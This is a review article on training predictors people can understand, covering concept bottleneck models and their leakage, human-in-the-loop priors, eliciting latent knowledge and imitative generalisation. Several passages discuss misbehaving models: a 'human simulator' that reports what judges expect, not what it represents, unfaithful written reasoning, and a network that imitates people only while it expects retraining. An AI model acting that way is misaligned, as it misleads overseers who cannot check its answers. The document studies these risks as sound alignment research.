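# Training Predictors That People Can Understand, from Model Internals and Human Judgements

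## Predictions that people cannot check, and the terms needed to discuss them

A neural network is a computer program that learns to predict from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It can become very accurate even though the people who trained it cannot say what it has learned or why it gives a particular answer. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by training the network, or a second model that reads its inner workings, to produce something people can understand and use.

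A neural network can usually tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which retina specialists cannot readily do. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on tens of thousands of these photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was right on 86.5% of later photographs from the same study. Specialists knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas, so nobody could have taught the network what to look for.

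Heat maps, which mark the regions of a photograph that most influenced the network's answer, pointed here to the optic nerve and the main blood vessels. But a heat map shows only where those regions are, not what the network detects there, as Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*. They trained their own network, used its heat maps to form guesses, and then tested the guesses by measuring retinas. Men's retinas were slightly darker around the optic nerve, and their vessels branched a little more. These differences are between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, so the two sexes mostly overlap, and the network may or may not rely on them. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describe the features behind such predictions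 as elusive. Their own formula combines 42 measurements chosen by people, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and colours at nine spots, and it classifies 80.4% of eyes correctly in a Japanese population aged 40 and over.

A person can therefore have the network's answers, and good reason to trust most of them, without knowing what information they are based on. This does little harm when a network predicts sex from retinal images, because anyone can check the answers against a registry that records each patient's sex, but it could do more harm elsewhere. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes networks that predict a patient's race from X-rays and scans in which experts see no obvious sign of it. A hospital would want to know whether a diagnostic network uses the same information, and no registry records that.

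### What goes on inside a network

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as a set of connected processing units arranged in *layers*, each working on the results of the one before. A unit typically multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. In an image network, the early layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. To set the weights, a training program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works out which small change in each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

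The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the *activations* vary from one input to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of its input. Anything the retina network has detected about a particular eye must pass through its activations for that photograph, but no engineer assigned a meaning to any of the numbers.

Language models, the networks that produce text, have a layout that makes activations easy to collect. The model cuts its text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each. This running list is the *residual stream*. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on how these models work, explains that every layer reads its input from the stream and then writes its result back. Writing back means adding, so for one token and one block of the model:

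*stream after the block = stream before the block + attention output + MLP output*

Attention brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The Bau Lab, which studies the internals of networks, describes it as the communication between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small ordinary network that works on one token's list at a time. Because each step adds to the stream, what an early layer added can remain available to a much later one. A researcher can stop the model at any depth and copy the list. For language models, "activation" usually means such a copy.

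The simplest tool for reading an activation is a *probe*, a small classifier that detects one property. To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model statements that people know to be true or false and saves the activation *h* from one layer for each statement. She then looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·h + b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. Training the probe does not change the network under study, which is called the *target model*. If the probe works on new statements, the property can be recovered from that layer, but the target model may not use it.

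Other methods do change the model. *Fine-tuning* trains a model further, after its main training, on a narrower set of examples. *Reinforcement learning* scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely, rather than giving the model correct answers to copy. When the scores come from people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

All these methods rely on generalizing from the training examples to other questions. Statisticians call data *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when each item is drawn separately from the same source. If the later questions come from the same source as the training examples, a developer can hold back some examples, measure the error rate on them, and expect about the same rate afterwards. If the source changes, the error rate may change too. Korot and colleagues also tried their network on 252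 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which came from a different camera and from patients with far more eye disease, and accuracy fell to 78.6%. Nearly all of the loss came from eyes with damage at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of those eyes, compared with 85.4% of the rest. Korot and colleagues could measure this because they knew the correct answer for every Moorfields patient.

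### Three meanings of "understandable"

Someone who asks for an understandable model may want output that is clear, coherent and convincing, output they can use to correctly predict the world or the model's next answer, or a true report of what the model computes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these qualities plausibility, utility and faithfulness. Utility in her sense covers any goal the user has, including better prediction. She treats the three as separate dimensions because an explanation can be readable and persuasive but have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

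Suppose a doctor asks why the retina network labelled one photograph female. She might be told, "The vessels have a soft, delicate look." That is easy to read, but it won't help her classify the next photograph, and suppose also that nothing in the network corresponds to it. She might instead get the formula of Yamashita and colleagues, a list of 42 coefficients. With measuring software, she could use it to classify about four eyes in five correctly, at least among patients like theirs. But hardly anyone can take in a sum of 42 weighted terms, and the formula describes a separate statistical model rather than the network. Or she might get a printout of every weight and activation involved. It would describe the computation completely accurately, but it would contain tens of millions of numbers, and she could neither read it nor predict anything with it.

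Two of the qualities can also be present without faithfulness. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that this text can present a valid and convincing route to the solution without being the computation that the model performed. A student could learn the method from the text and solve the next problem with it, but she would have learned little about the model.

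How useful an output is depends partly on the person using it. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes two pacemaker models that most cardiologists have difficulty telling apart on an image. A network can distinguish them, and its heat map marks the feature that differs most clearly. People who have been shown that feature find the task straightforward. Heat maps of the retina have the same form but do not help in this way, because a specialist who looks at the marked area still does not see the difference.

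Confusing the three does the most damage when an explanation is readable but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because it could have legal consequences. Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to test. People can say whether they understand a text, and an experimenter can count how often it helps them predict, but nobody can observe the model's reasoning in human terms and compare the text with it. Researchers have to use indirect tests, which, Sun notes, rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

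### Where the training signal comes from, and where it stops

To train for any of these qualities, a developer needs a signal that ranks one output above another. The most familiar is the human *label*, the answer that a person or a record supplies for an example. In the UK Biobank test set, Korot and colleagues found one photograph of a person whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, but it counted as a mistake. One photograph is no evidence about what the network had learned, but it shows that the scoring rule rewards agreement with the record, even when the record differs from the fact the developer had in mind.

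A developer can also ask people to rate explanations. Raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and persuasive, but they do not see the computation, so their ratings push a model towards plausibility. Training on explanations that people wrote has the same weakness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* concludes that training a text generator on them does not guarantee faithfulness. Ratings can also reward usefulness if the developer measures how well people predict after reading an explanation, but then somebody must know the right predictions.

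The third source is the target model's own activations. They exist for every input, including inputs that no person could label, and they are part of the model's computation, so they seem the natural place to look for a signal about faithfulness. But they are only numbers, and a developer must find a way to connect them to words. In one recent design, the natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in text and a second reconstructs the activation from that text. The pair's score depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation.

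Most training still depends on labels, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a question for which developers have none. A model receives weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and it answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same reports. When the question is about temperature, they give the answer 1 point if it matches the report and 0 if it does not. When the question is whether the sun was shining, they have nothing to compare the answer with, because no instrument recorded it. The model may well have a good estimate, since sunshine affects the other measurements, but the developers cannot compute any score that depends directly on the sunshine. The paper calls such a fact *latent*, meaning hidden from the people who ask about it.

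Giving people all of the model's data does not necessarily help. In another of their examples, a drone streams its camera picture and lidar readings (distances measured by laser) to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone's software receives but cannot interpret the cloud of lidar points, while the software may represent the shape and distance of the surrounding objects much more accurately. Better instruments can make some hidden facts visible. Astronomers had only inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues nonetheless think it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

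Asking a language model the question in plain words is also not enough. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the AI research group EleutherAI, gives one reason. These models first learn to continue human text, and people often say false things, so the most likely continuation is not always the truthful one. A person who asks because she does not know the answer will not catch the error.

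The developers must therefore train on questions they can check and hope that the model treats the others in the same way. The i.i.d. condition does not justify this hope, because the two groups of questions are not random draws from one source. They differ in whether a person can find out the answer, and that difference may greatly affect what the model has learned. One model, usually called a *direct translator*, might report what it internally represents as true. Another, usually called a *human simulator*, might report what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence at hand. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses these names. Both models give the same answer and earn the same score when the evidence leads the judge to the truth and the direct translator also represents it correctly. Their answers differ on questions where the judge would be wrong, but the developers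 have no correct labels for those questions and so cannot use them to tell the two models apart.

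## Using human judgements to choose understandable models (2018 to 2020)

Researchers first brought human judgements into training on tasks that had correct labels. Developers could use the labels to measure how well each candidate model predicted, so they needed people only to find out which of the accurate models were understandable. Instead of asking people, developers usually relied on a *proxy*, a number that a program computes from the model alone. For a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, the proxy might be the tree's depth or the number of different features (input measurements) it uses.

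Proxies are quick to compute, but they may not match what people find easy to understand. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. In their simulations, the model ranked best by one proxy could rank far down by another. They therefore measured interpretability directly with human subjects.

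### Response time as a measure of understanding

Their method starts from a standard formula in Bayesian statistics. For a model *M* and data *X*:

*p(M | X) ∝ p(X | M) × p(M)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the model fits the data. The second, the *prior*, expresses a preference among models before anyone looks at the fit, and statisticians often use it to favour models with few or small weights. Lage and colleagues let people's responses set the prior. (Imitative generalisation, a later proposal, also has a human prior, but it ranks hypotheses by how plausible people find them.)

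The likelihood is roughly an accuracy threshold, and all models above it count as equally good. To measure the prior, an experimenter shows people a tree and the feature values of one example and asks what the tree predicts. The score for that example is a time limit minus the mean response time, or zero if people take longer than the limit, and *p(M)* is proportional to the average score over many examples. With a 60-second limit, a tree that people follow in 20 seconds would score 40, and one that takes them 45 seconds would score 15.

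Every value of *p(M)* requires a user study, so the search can measure only a few. A program first trained 500 varied decision trees for each task without human help. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then used the response times for similar trees to estimate the time for each untested tree, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Participants next tested the tree with the lowest value of *estimated time − uncertainty*. A tree with an estimate of 24 seconds and an uncertainty of 8 would be tested before one with an estimate of 20 and an uncertainty of 2, because it might turn out to be much faster.

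The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. Seven of them worked with trees that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and nine with trees that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous. In each of ten rounds they answered eight questions about one tree. Response times fell over the rounds. The search moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for mushrooms, and towards trees that used the fewest features for the census, although the program had no access to these proxies. The differences were not statistically significant with so few participants, so the experiment only suggests that the right proxy depends on the task.

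Recruiting more participants would not have solved this cheaply. In a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, two quite different trees had mean response times of 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, and times varied too much between workers for the search to distinguish the trees. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run at that sample size would cost about $1,000, and the results would still have been noisy.

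A participant who follows a decision tree sees the entire model, so the explanation is necessarily faithful. A neural network is too large to follow this way, so Lage and colleagues fitted a small tree that imitates the network's answers near one input. The response time would then apply to that tree. They required the tree to agree with the network on 90% of nearby test points, so it could still be wrong about the network on up to one point in ten. They tried this version only with computed proxies in place of participants.

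### Letting people decide what belongs to a concept

A short tree doesn't help much if the reader doesn't understand its questions. Hospital records contain thousands of separate codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but doctors think in terms of concepts such as anxiety or poor sleep. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) puts a layer of such concepts between the codes and the prediction. Each concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if at least one of those codes appears in the record. The model gives each concept a weight, adds up the weights of the concepts the patient has, and converts the total into a probability.

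The user begins each list with a single code, such as "generalized anxiety". The program then proposes further codes one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each. From the 5% of untried codes that would most improve the model's predictions, the program proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept. It estimates this from how often each code occurs in the same records as codes the user has already accepted or rejected. A user might reject "other insomnia", for example, to preserve the meaning of the anxiety concept, even if adding the code would improve predictions. Users therefore define the concept directly, without having to read and label whole patient records.

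The experiment used two data sets, one to predict from the words in Yelp reviews whether a restaurant was rated good or bad, and the other to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant. Lage and Doshi-Velez wrote the correct list for each concept in advance, and a simulated user accepted any proposal on that list. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts agreed with the intended ones in 70.7% of cases for Yelp and 77.8% for the patients, compared with 61.2% and 64.8% for the best competing interactive methods. The final predictions were right 78.0% and 60.6% of the time, whereas a random forest, an accurate but opaque method that combines many decision trees, reached 93.5% and 67.0%. Some of that gap may come from the choice of concepts, since the program could add codes to a concept but could not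 suggest a new one.

*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, an earlier version of this work, describes a session with a practising psychiatrist, who found most of the decisions "almost instantaneous". The exceptions, which would not slow a simulated user, were codes associated with a concept but not quite part of it, such as type II diabetes for "overweight". The model from that session lists type II diabetes under "overweight", so a diabetic patient of normal weight could count as overweight, but readers can see this because the model's full definition is visible.

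### Training for the person's decision

A person can follow a model perfectly and still decide badly. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, which they revised in 2021, made the quality of the human decision the training target. Their network turns each case *x* into a representation *φ(x)*, which a program displays as a picture. A person looks at it and takes a decision *h(φ(x))*. Training should find the *φ* that minimises

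*the sum over all cases of loss(y, h(φ(x)))*

where *y* is the true outcome. The obstacle is *h*. To adjust the network's weights, a training program would have to trace their effect on the loss through a human mind, for which no one has a formula.

Hilgard and colleagues used a second network, *ĥ*, to stand in for the person. Training repeats three steps: people make decisions using the current pictures, *ĥ* learns to predict those decisions, and the first network changes its pictures so that *ĥ* makes better decisions. The new pictures may lie outside the range *ĥ* was trained on, so people have to make decisions again in the next round. *ĥ* only needs to be accurate enough near the current pictures to show which direction to change them in.

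In a first study, 12 computer science students looked at clouds of points that formed an X or an O when seen from the right direction. The network learned from their answers how to rotate the cloud, and the students' accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth. A projection could be unreadable to a person even when a machine classifier was fully accurate on it, so training the network for its own accuracy would not have produced the same projections.

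The main study, with about 6,000 decisions from Mechanical Turk workers, used real loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. Workers saw the main facts of an application and a computer-generated face whose expression the network controlled, then chose whether to approve the loan. The instructions said that the face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant, but didn't explain how to read its expressions. Guessing would be right about half the time. Workers who saw only the facts were right 57.5% of the time, and workers who also saw the face reached 69% after six rounds. A network deciding on its own reached 73%.

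The face conveyed more than a yes-or-no prediction, since accuracy fell when Hilgard and colleagues swapped faces between applications for which *ĥ* predicted the same decision. But a third group of workers, who saw a predicted probability of repayment instead of a face, did very slightly better than those who saw the face. The face may have changed how people used the advice. Workers with the face reported relying on the facts at least as much as on the advice in 83% of cases, compared with 47% for those who saw the probability.

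A simulation by Hilgard and colleagues shows a case where training a model to improve a person's decisions could work better than training it for its own accuracy. A patient's risk depends partly on how long the patient waited before coming to hospital, which the doctor knows but the model is not given. A model trained for its own accuracy gives weight to race and income because they correlate with the delay, and the simulated doctors then mostly ignore what they know about it. The model trained to improve the doctors' decisions dropped race and income, and correct decisions rose from 89.4% to 100%. The researchers wrote the rule by which these doctors behaved, so the result shows that the method can exploit such a rule but is weak evidence about real doctors.

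This kind of training rewards only usefulness. A worker may make better decisions because a face looks trustworthy, without learning anything about the loan or the network. Hilgard and colleagues also warn that a system built to influence decisions could serve goals the user does not share. The loss requires the true outcome *y* of every training case, so the method cannot be applied directly to facts that nobody can check.

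### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the neural network but forced its prediction to pass through concepts that people had labelled. A first part, *g*, turns the input *x* into a score for each concept, and a second part, *f*, predicts the label *y* from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of osteoarthritis. A developer can convert an ordinary network by giving one of its layers exactly as many units as there are concepts and training both parts together on

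*total loss = label loss + λ × sum of the concept losses*

The concept losses measure how far each score is from the value that people recorded, and *λ* sets their weight in training. When *λ* is zero, the concept losses don't constrain how the network uses the layer. When *λ* is very high, training approaches a *sequential* scheme, in which *g* learns the concepts first and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores. In the *independent* scheme, *f* learns from the true concept values rather than *g*'s scores.

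In Koh and colleagues' two tests, the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. They also trained probes to find the knee concepts in the ordinary network's activations. The probes had an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck's scores, so training the network with the concepts from the start made its predictions of them more accurate.

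The main advantage is that a person can correct the model while using it. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she sets that score to "absent" and *f* computes a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts lowered the error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, they didn't test this with radiologists, and in the bird experiments they assumed that experts make no mistakes.

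Corrections do not always help. When Koh and colleagues lowered *λ* to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. The second part of that model had learned to use the scores for something other than what their names described.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information about things other than the concept it is meant to measure, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose a network scores handwritten digits on the concept "is a four". It gives most nines a score of 0.03, because they look a little like fours, and most zeros a score of 0.001. Both scores round to "no", which is correct. But a second network that receives the exact scores can learn that 0.03 goes with an odd digit and 0.001 with an even one.

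In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all fours and fives from a set of digits, kept equal numbers of odd and even ones, and trained a network to predict the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd from even. Yet a second network, given only the first network's concept scores, distinguished them with 69% accuracy. Joint training did not cause this, because the first network had never seen a label for odd or even. Its scores depend on how far each digit lies from the boundary of the concept, and that distance also reflects other properties of the image.

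Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. Those two numbers settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the third. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting half. With the true concept values, two such cases tie only if the first two numbers disagree in both, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best possible AUC is 3/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its scores for the first two numbers also carried information about the third.

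A person who reads those scores will misjudge what the prediction rests on. She may also do harm by correcting one, since the true value replaces everything else the score carried. Leakage gives no warning in the form of lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, and even accurate concepts can have it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

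*leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)*

where *H* is the uncertainty about the label *y*, *c* stands for the yes-or-no concepts and *ĉ* for the exact scores. In the digit experiment *c* never varies, so everything the second network gained over guessing was leakage.

The obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but making predictions worse. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident that it prevents leakage, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image. They also tried adding an unnamed unit for whatever the concepts missed, but it did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports substantially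 less leakage with a training penalty that limits how much information about the input the concepts can hold.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more information each predicted concept carried about the label than its true value did. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run of each design.

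### Bottlenecks in language models

Text has no fixed list of concepts like the one radiologists use for knees, and nobody can label millions of documents by hand. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT list concepts for each class of text, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and used another program to score every text on every concept by similarity of meaning. They then set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept. This correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

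Sun and colleagues present the correction as a way to repair wrong scores, but it also makes the concept scores depend on the label. A positive review that complains about prices gets a zero for "overpriced", so the model learns a concept closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". One of their tests fits this reading. After they removed "overpriced" from the model, its predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model found the idea of overpricing in only 79% of them. The checking model may have been wrong about some of the other 564, but the "overpriced" score may also have measured something else in those reviews. Paid raters gave the match between concepts and texts an average of 4.1 out of 5, but they saw only the texts with the highest scores for each concept, so they could have missed leakage in texts with low scores.

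Writing text takes far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so for this task Sun and colleagues added a layer of unnamed units beside the concepts. This created a risk that the model would ignore the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail. They then set one concept to a high value and checked whether the model wrote about it. On a data set with 14 topics, this worked 76% of the time, compared with 21% without the extra training. Both versions recognised the topic of a text with over 99% accuracy, so accurate concept scores are poor evidence that a model uses the concepts when it writes.

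Developers have since built the bottleneck into a language model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs. An automated system extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. Just before the output, the model's activations pass through a layer that splits the score of each possible next word into a sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added and turn it up or down. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also trained versions of different sizes and found that the penalty from the concept layer was small and did not grow with model size.

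Other designs place the bottleneck elsewhere. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), the network learns its own concept dimensions at several layers. This removes the need for a list of concepts, but people must then work out what each dimension means. Predictive concept decoders put the bottleneck in a second model that reads the target model's activations.

None of this has removed the conditions that cause leakage. Steerling-8B still sends part of each prediction through unnamed channels, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a direct route for leakage. Madsen and colleagues report that larger versions separate named from unnamed information more cleanly and rely more on the named concepts. This is encouraging, but the measurements are the developers' own. The exact sum can show that a concept called "contract law" raised a word's score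 by a certain amount, but not that the concept's score contains only information about contract law.

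## Imitative generalisation: searching for explanations people can predict with (2020 to 2021)

Concept bottlenecks and the other methods of 2018 to 2020 depend on labelled examples, and developers have good reason to trust the results only on cases similar to those examples. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) considered a developer who has answers to one set of questions, D, but needs answers to a different set, D′. In his forecasting example, D contains questions about recent years, whose outcomes people know, and D′ contains questions about the coming years.

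The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D′. Many networks would fit D about equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the developer gets. Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, describes the procedure's built-in preference for some networks over others as a strange kind of prior. It may favour the network with the smallest weights, for instance, and small weights have little to do with what a person would conclude from the same data. The network it favours could also be a human simulator, which gives the answers people expect.

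If D were small, a person could study it and make the forecasts herself. If D′ were too large for her to answer in full, she could answer a random sample and a network could learn to imitate her answers. But nobody can read a D with billions of examples, so Christiano proposed that a program search for a few pages of background material that would let people predict well without seeing D. The pages might contain methods for extrapolating trends, some important assumptions about the world, and estimates of many quantities.

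Beth Barnes (2021) restated the idea more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* and gave it its current name. She calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm, because several of its steps are open problems.

### How the search works

Barnes explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. The photographs in D have correct breed labels and those in D′ have none. Every husky in D is on snow, but some of the huskies in D′ are on grass. The workers who will label D′ know what dogs are but don't know the breeds, and they have no guidebook. The program has to find one for them, so the background material, *z*, is a text that tells them how to recognise each breed. The scheme has five steps:

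1. Workers read candidate texts and judge how plausible each one is before seeing any evidence. A network called *M_prior* learns to predict the logarithm of the probability they would give it.
2. Workers look at a photograph *x* from D together with a candidate text *z*, and judge how likely the label *y* is if the text is right. A second network, *M_L*, learns to predict the logarithm of that probability.
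3. A program searches for the text with the highest value of *M_prior(z) + the sum of M_L(y | x, z) over all the labelled photographs in D*. As the search moves to new kinds of text, workers judge some of those as well, and the developers retrain both networks.
4. Workers receive the winning text and use it to label a random sample of photographs from D′.
5. A third network, *M_test*, learns to imitate those labels, and then labels the rest of D′.

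The first two networks stand in for the workers because the search needs far more judgements than people could make. Comparing 10,000 texts on 1,000 photographs would take 10 million judgements. People also find it hard to put a probability on a whole text, so Barnes would ask them which of two texts is more plausible and train the network on their answers.

*M_L* learns what a worker would say after reading the text, right or wrong, rather than what a husky looks like. In a comment on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner worried that such a network might improve its predictions by storing facts about D in its weights. Christiano replied that this would not help, because the network is trained to match the person's judgement and not the true label. A fact about the data can therefore raise the score only if it is in *z*, where people can read it.

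The score therefore rewards two of the qualities that people want from an explanation, plausibility (through the prior) and usefulness for prediction (through the sum). Faithfulness needs no separate test as long as people predict from the text alone, because the text is then the model itself rather than a description of one.

### Why the networks only handle familiar cases

Each of the three networks works under the i.i.d. condition. *M_prior* and *M_L* score texts and photographs of the kind they have just learned from, and *M_test* learns from a random sample of D′ before labelling the rest. Developers can always check a network by asking a worker about another case and comparing their answers. Only the workers generalise from D to D′, by reading the text and applying it to new photographs, and *M_test* learns to imitate their judgements.

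These checks show whether a network agrees with the workers, but not whether the workers are right. If the winning text defines a husky as any dog on snow, workers who follow it will mislabel the huskies on grass. *M_test* will reproduce their mistakes, and its error rate on held-back labels could still be close to zero.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that even perfect sampling leaves room for rare failures. Suppose developers train a network on 1,000 human answers and then use it on 10,000 more questions. If each of its answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous, the network has about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only average quality and that developers need something else for rare failures. But he thought they would be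 worse off without the scheme, since they could not even tell whether a given answer was good.

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis, is more doubtful. A network might have learned a goal of its own and imitate people only because this helps it reach that goal. It might stop if it could detect that nobody would retrain it any more, and in practice conditions after training always differ somewhat from those during training. Barnes thinks the scheme still leaves developers to worry about rare or random failures, but no longer about a model that might mislead them on every question they can't check.

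### When the data outweigh the prior

In the dog example, a rule about the animal and a rule about white pixels fit D equally well, so the human prior decides between them. Real data would rarely give an exact tie. Suppose D also contains some malamutes, which look a lot like huskies, and they are all on grass. A worker who looks for white pixels in the bottom half of the picture would do slightly better on D than one who looks for a fluffy, wolf-like dog.

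In this invented example, workers find the sensible rule much more plausible than the white-pixel rule, with log priors of −5 and −20. They give the correct label an average log probability of −0.10 per photograph with the sensible rule (a probability of about 90%) and −0.08 with the white-pixel rule (about 92%).

| | Log prior | Fit on 100 images | Total for 100 | Fit on 1,000 images | Total for 1,000 |
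|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rule | −5 | −10 | **−15** | −100 | −105 |
| White-pixel rule | −20 | −8 | −28 | −80 | **−100** |

The sensible rule scores 13 points higher than the other rule on 100 photographs, but 5 points lower on 1,000. The prior always gives it a 15-point advantage, but the other rule gains 0.02 points on it with every photograph, so the two are level at 750. With a billion examples, an average gain of 0.000000015 points per example would cancel the prior's advantage. Christiano designed the method for data sets of about that size.

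This means that the human prior protects against a bad rule only when the good rules fit almost as well. Workers also have to get the size of their preference right. A gap of 15 on this scale means that one rule is about 3.3 million times as probable as the other. Most people would agree that the white-pixel rule is silly, but few could say whether the right factor is a thousand or a billion, and which rule wins on a large data set may depend on that factor.

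A better text could solve the problem in this example, but only if the search found it. It might describe the animal correctly and add that the huskies in this collection happen to be on snow. If workers gave this text a log prior of −8 and predicted as well with it as with the white-pixel rule, it would score −88 on 1,000 photographs, higher than both of the others. Workers would also know from the text that the snow is a coincidence, so they would ignore the background in D′.

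Mistakes in the labels create the same difficulty. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes pointed out that a model which reasons about how people produced the training data can predict their mistakes, while an honest model of the world will disagree with the labels in those cases. She was describing ordinary training, but any *z* that helped workers predict the mistakes would have the same advantage.

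### The link to Bayesian updating

If *z* is a single hypothesis, the score comes straight from Bayes' rule:

*p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × the product of p(y | x, z) over all examples in D*

Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum in step 3. If the examples are independent, the highest-scoring text is therefore the one that a person with this prior would consider most probable after studying all of D.

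Christiano wanted *z* to express uncertainty as well. A text about an epidemic might say that each infected person infects between two and three others on average, with every value in that range equally likely. Such a text describes a probability distribution *q* over many hypotheses *h*, so it makes little sense to ask for the probability that it is true. Christiano says that the prior term is then really a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far *q* is from the prior:

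*KL(q ‖ prior) = the sum over h of q(h) × log [q(h) / prior(h)]*

The divergence is zero if *q* equals the prior and positive otherwise, so it should count against a text. The formula in Barnes's appendix adds it, which would reward a text for departing from what people believed beforehand. The standard objective subtracts it:

*the sum over h of q(h) × log p(D | h) − KL(q ‖ prior) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)*

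The two sides are equal because *prior(h) × p(D | h) = p(D) × posterior(h)*. Since *log p(D)* is the same for every text, the best *q* has zero divergence from the posterior, which is the correct Bayesian answer.

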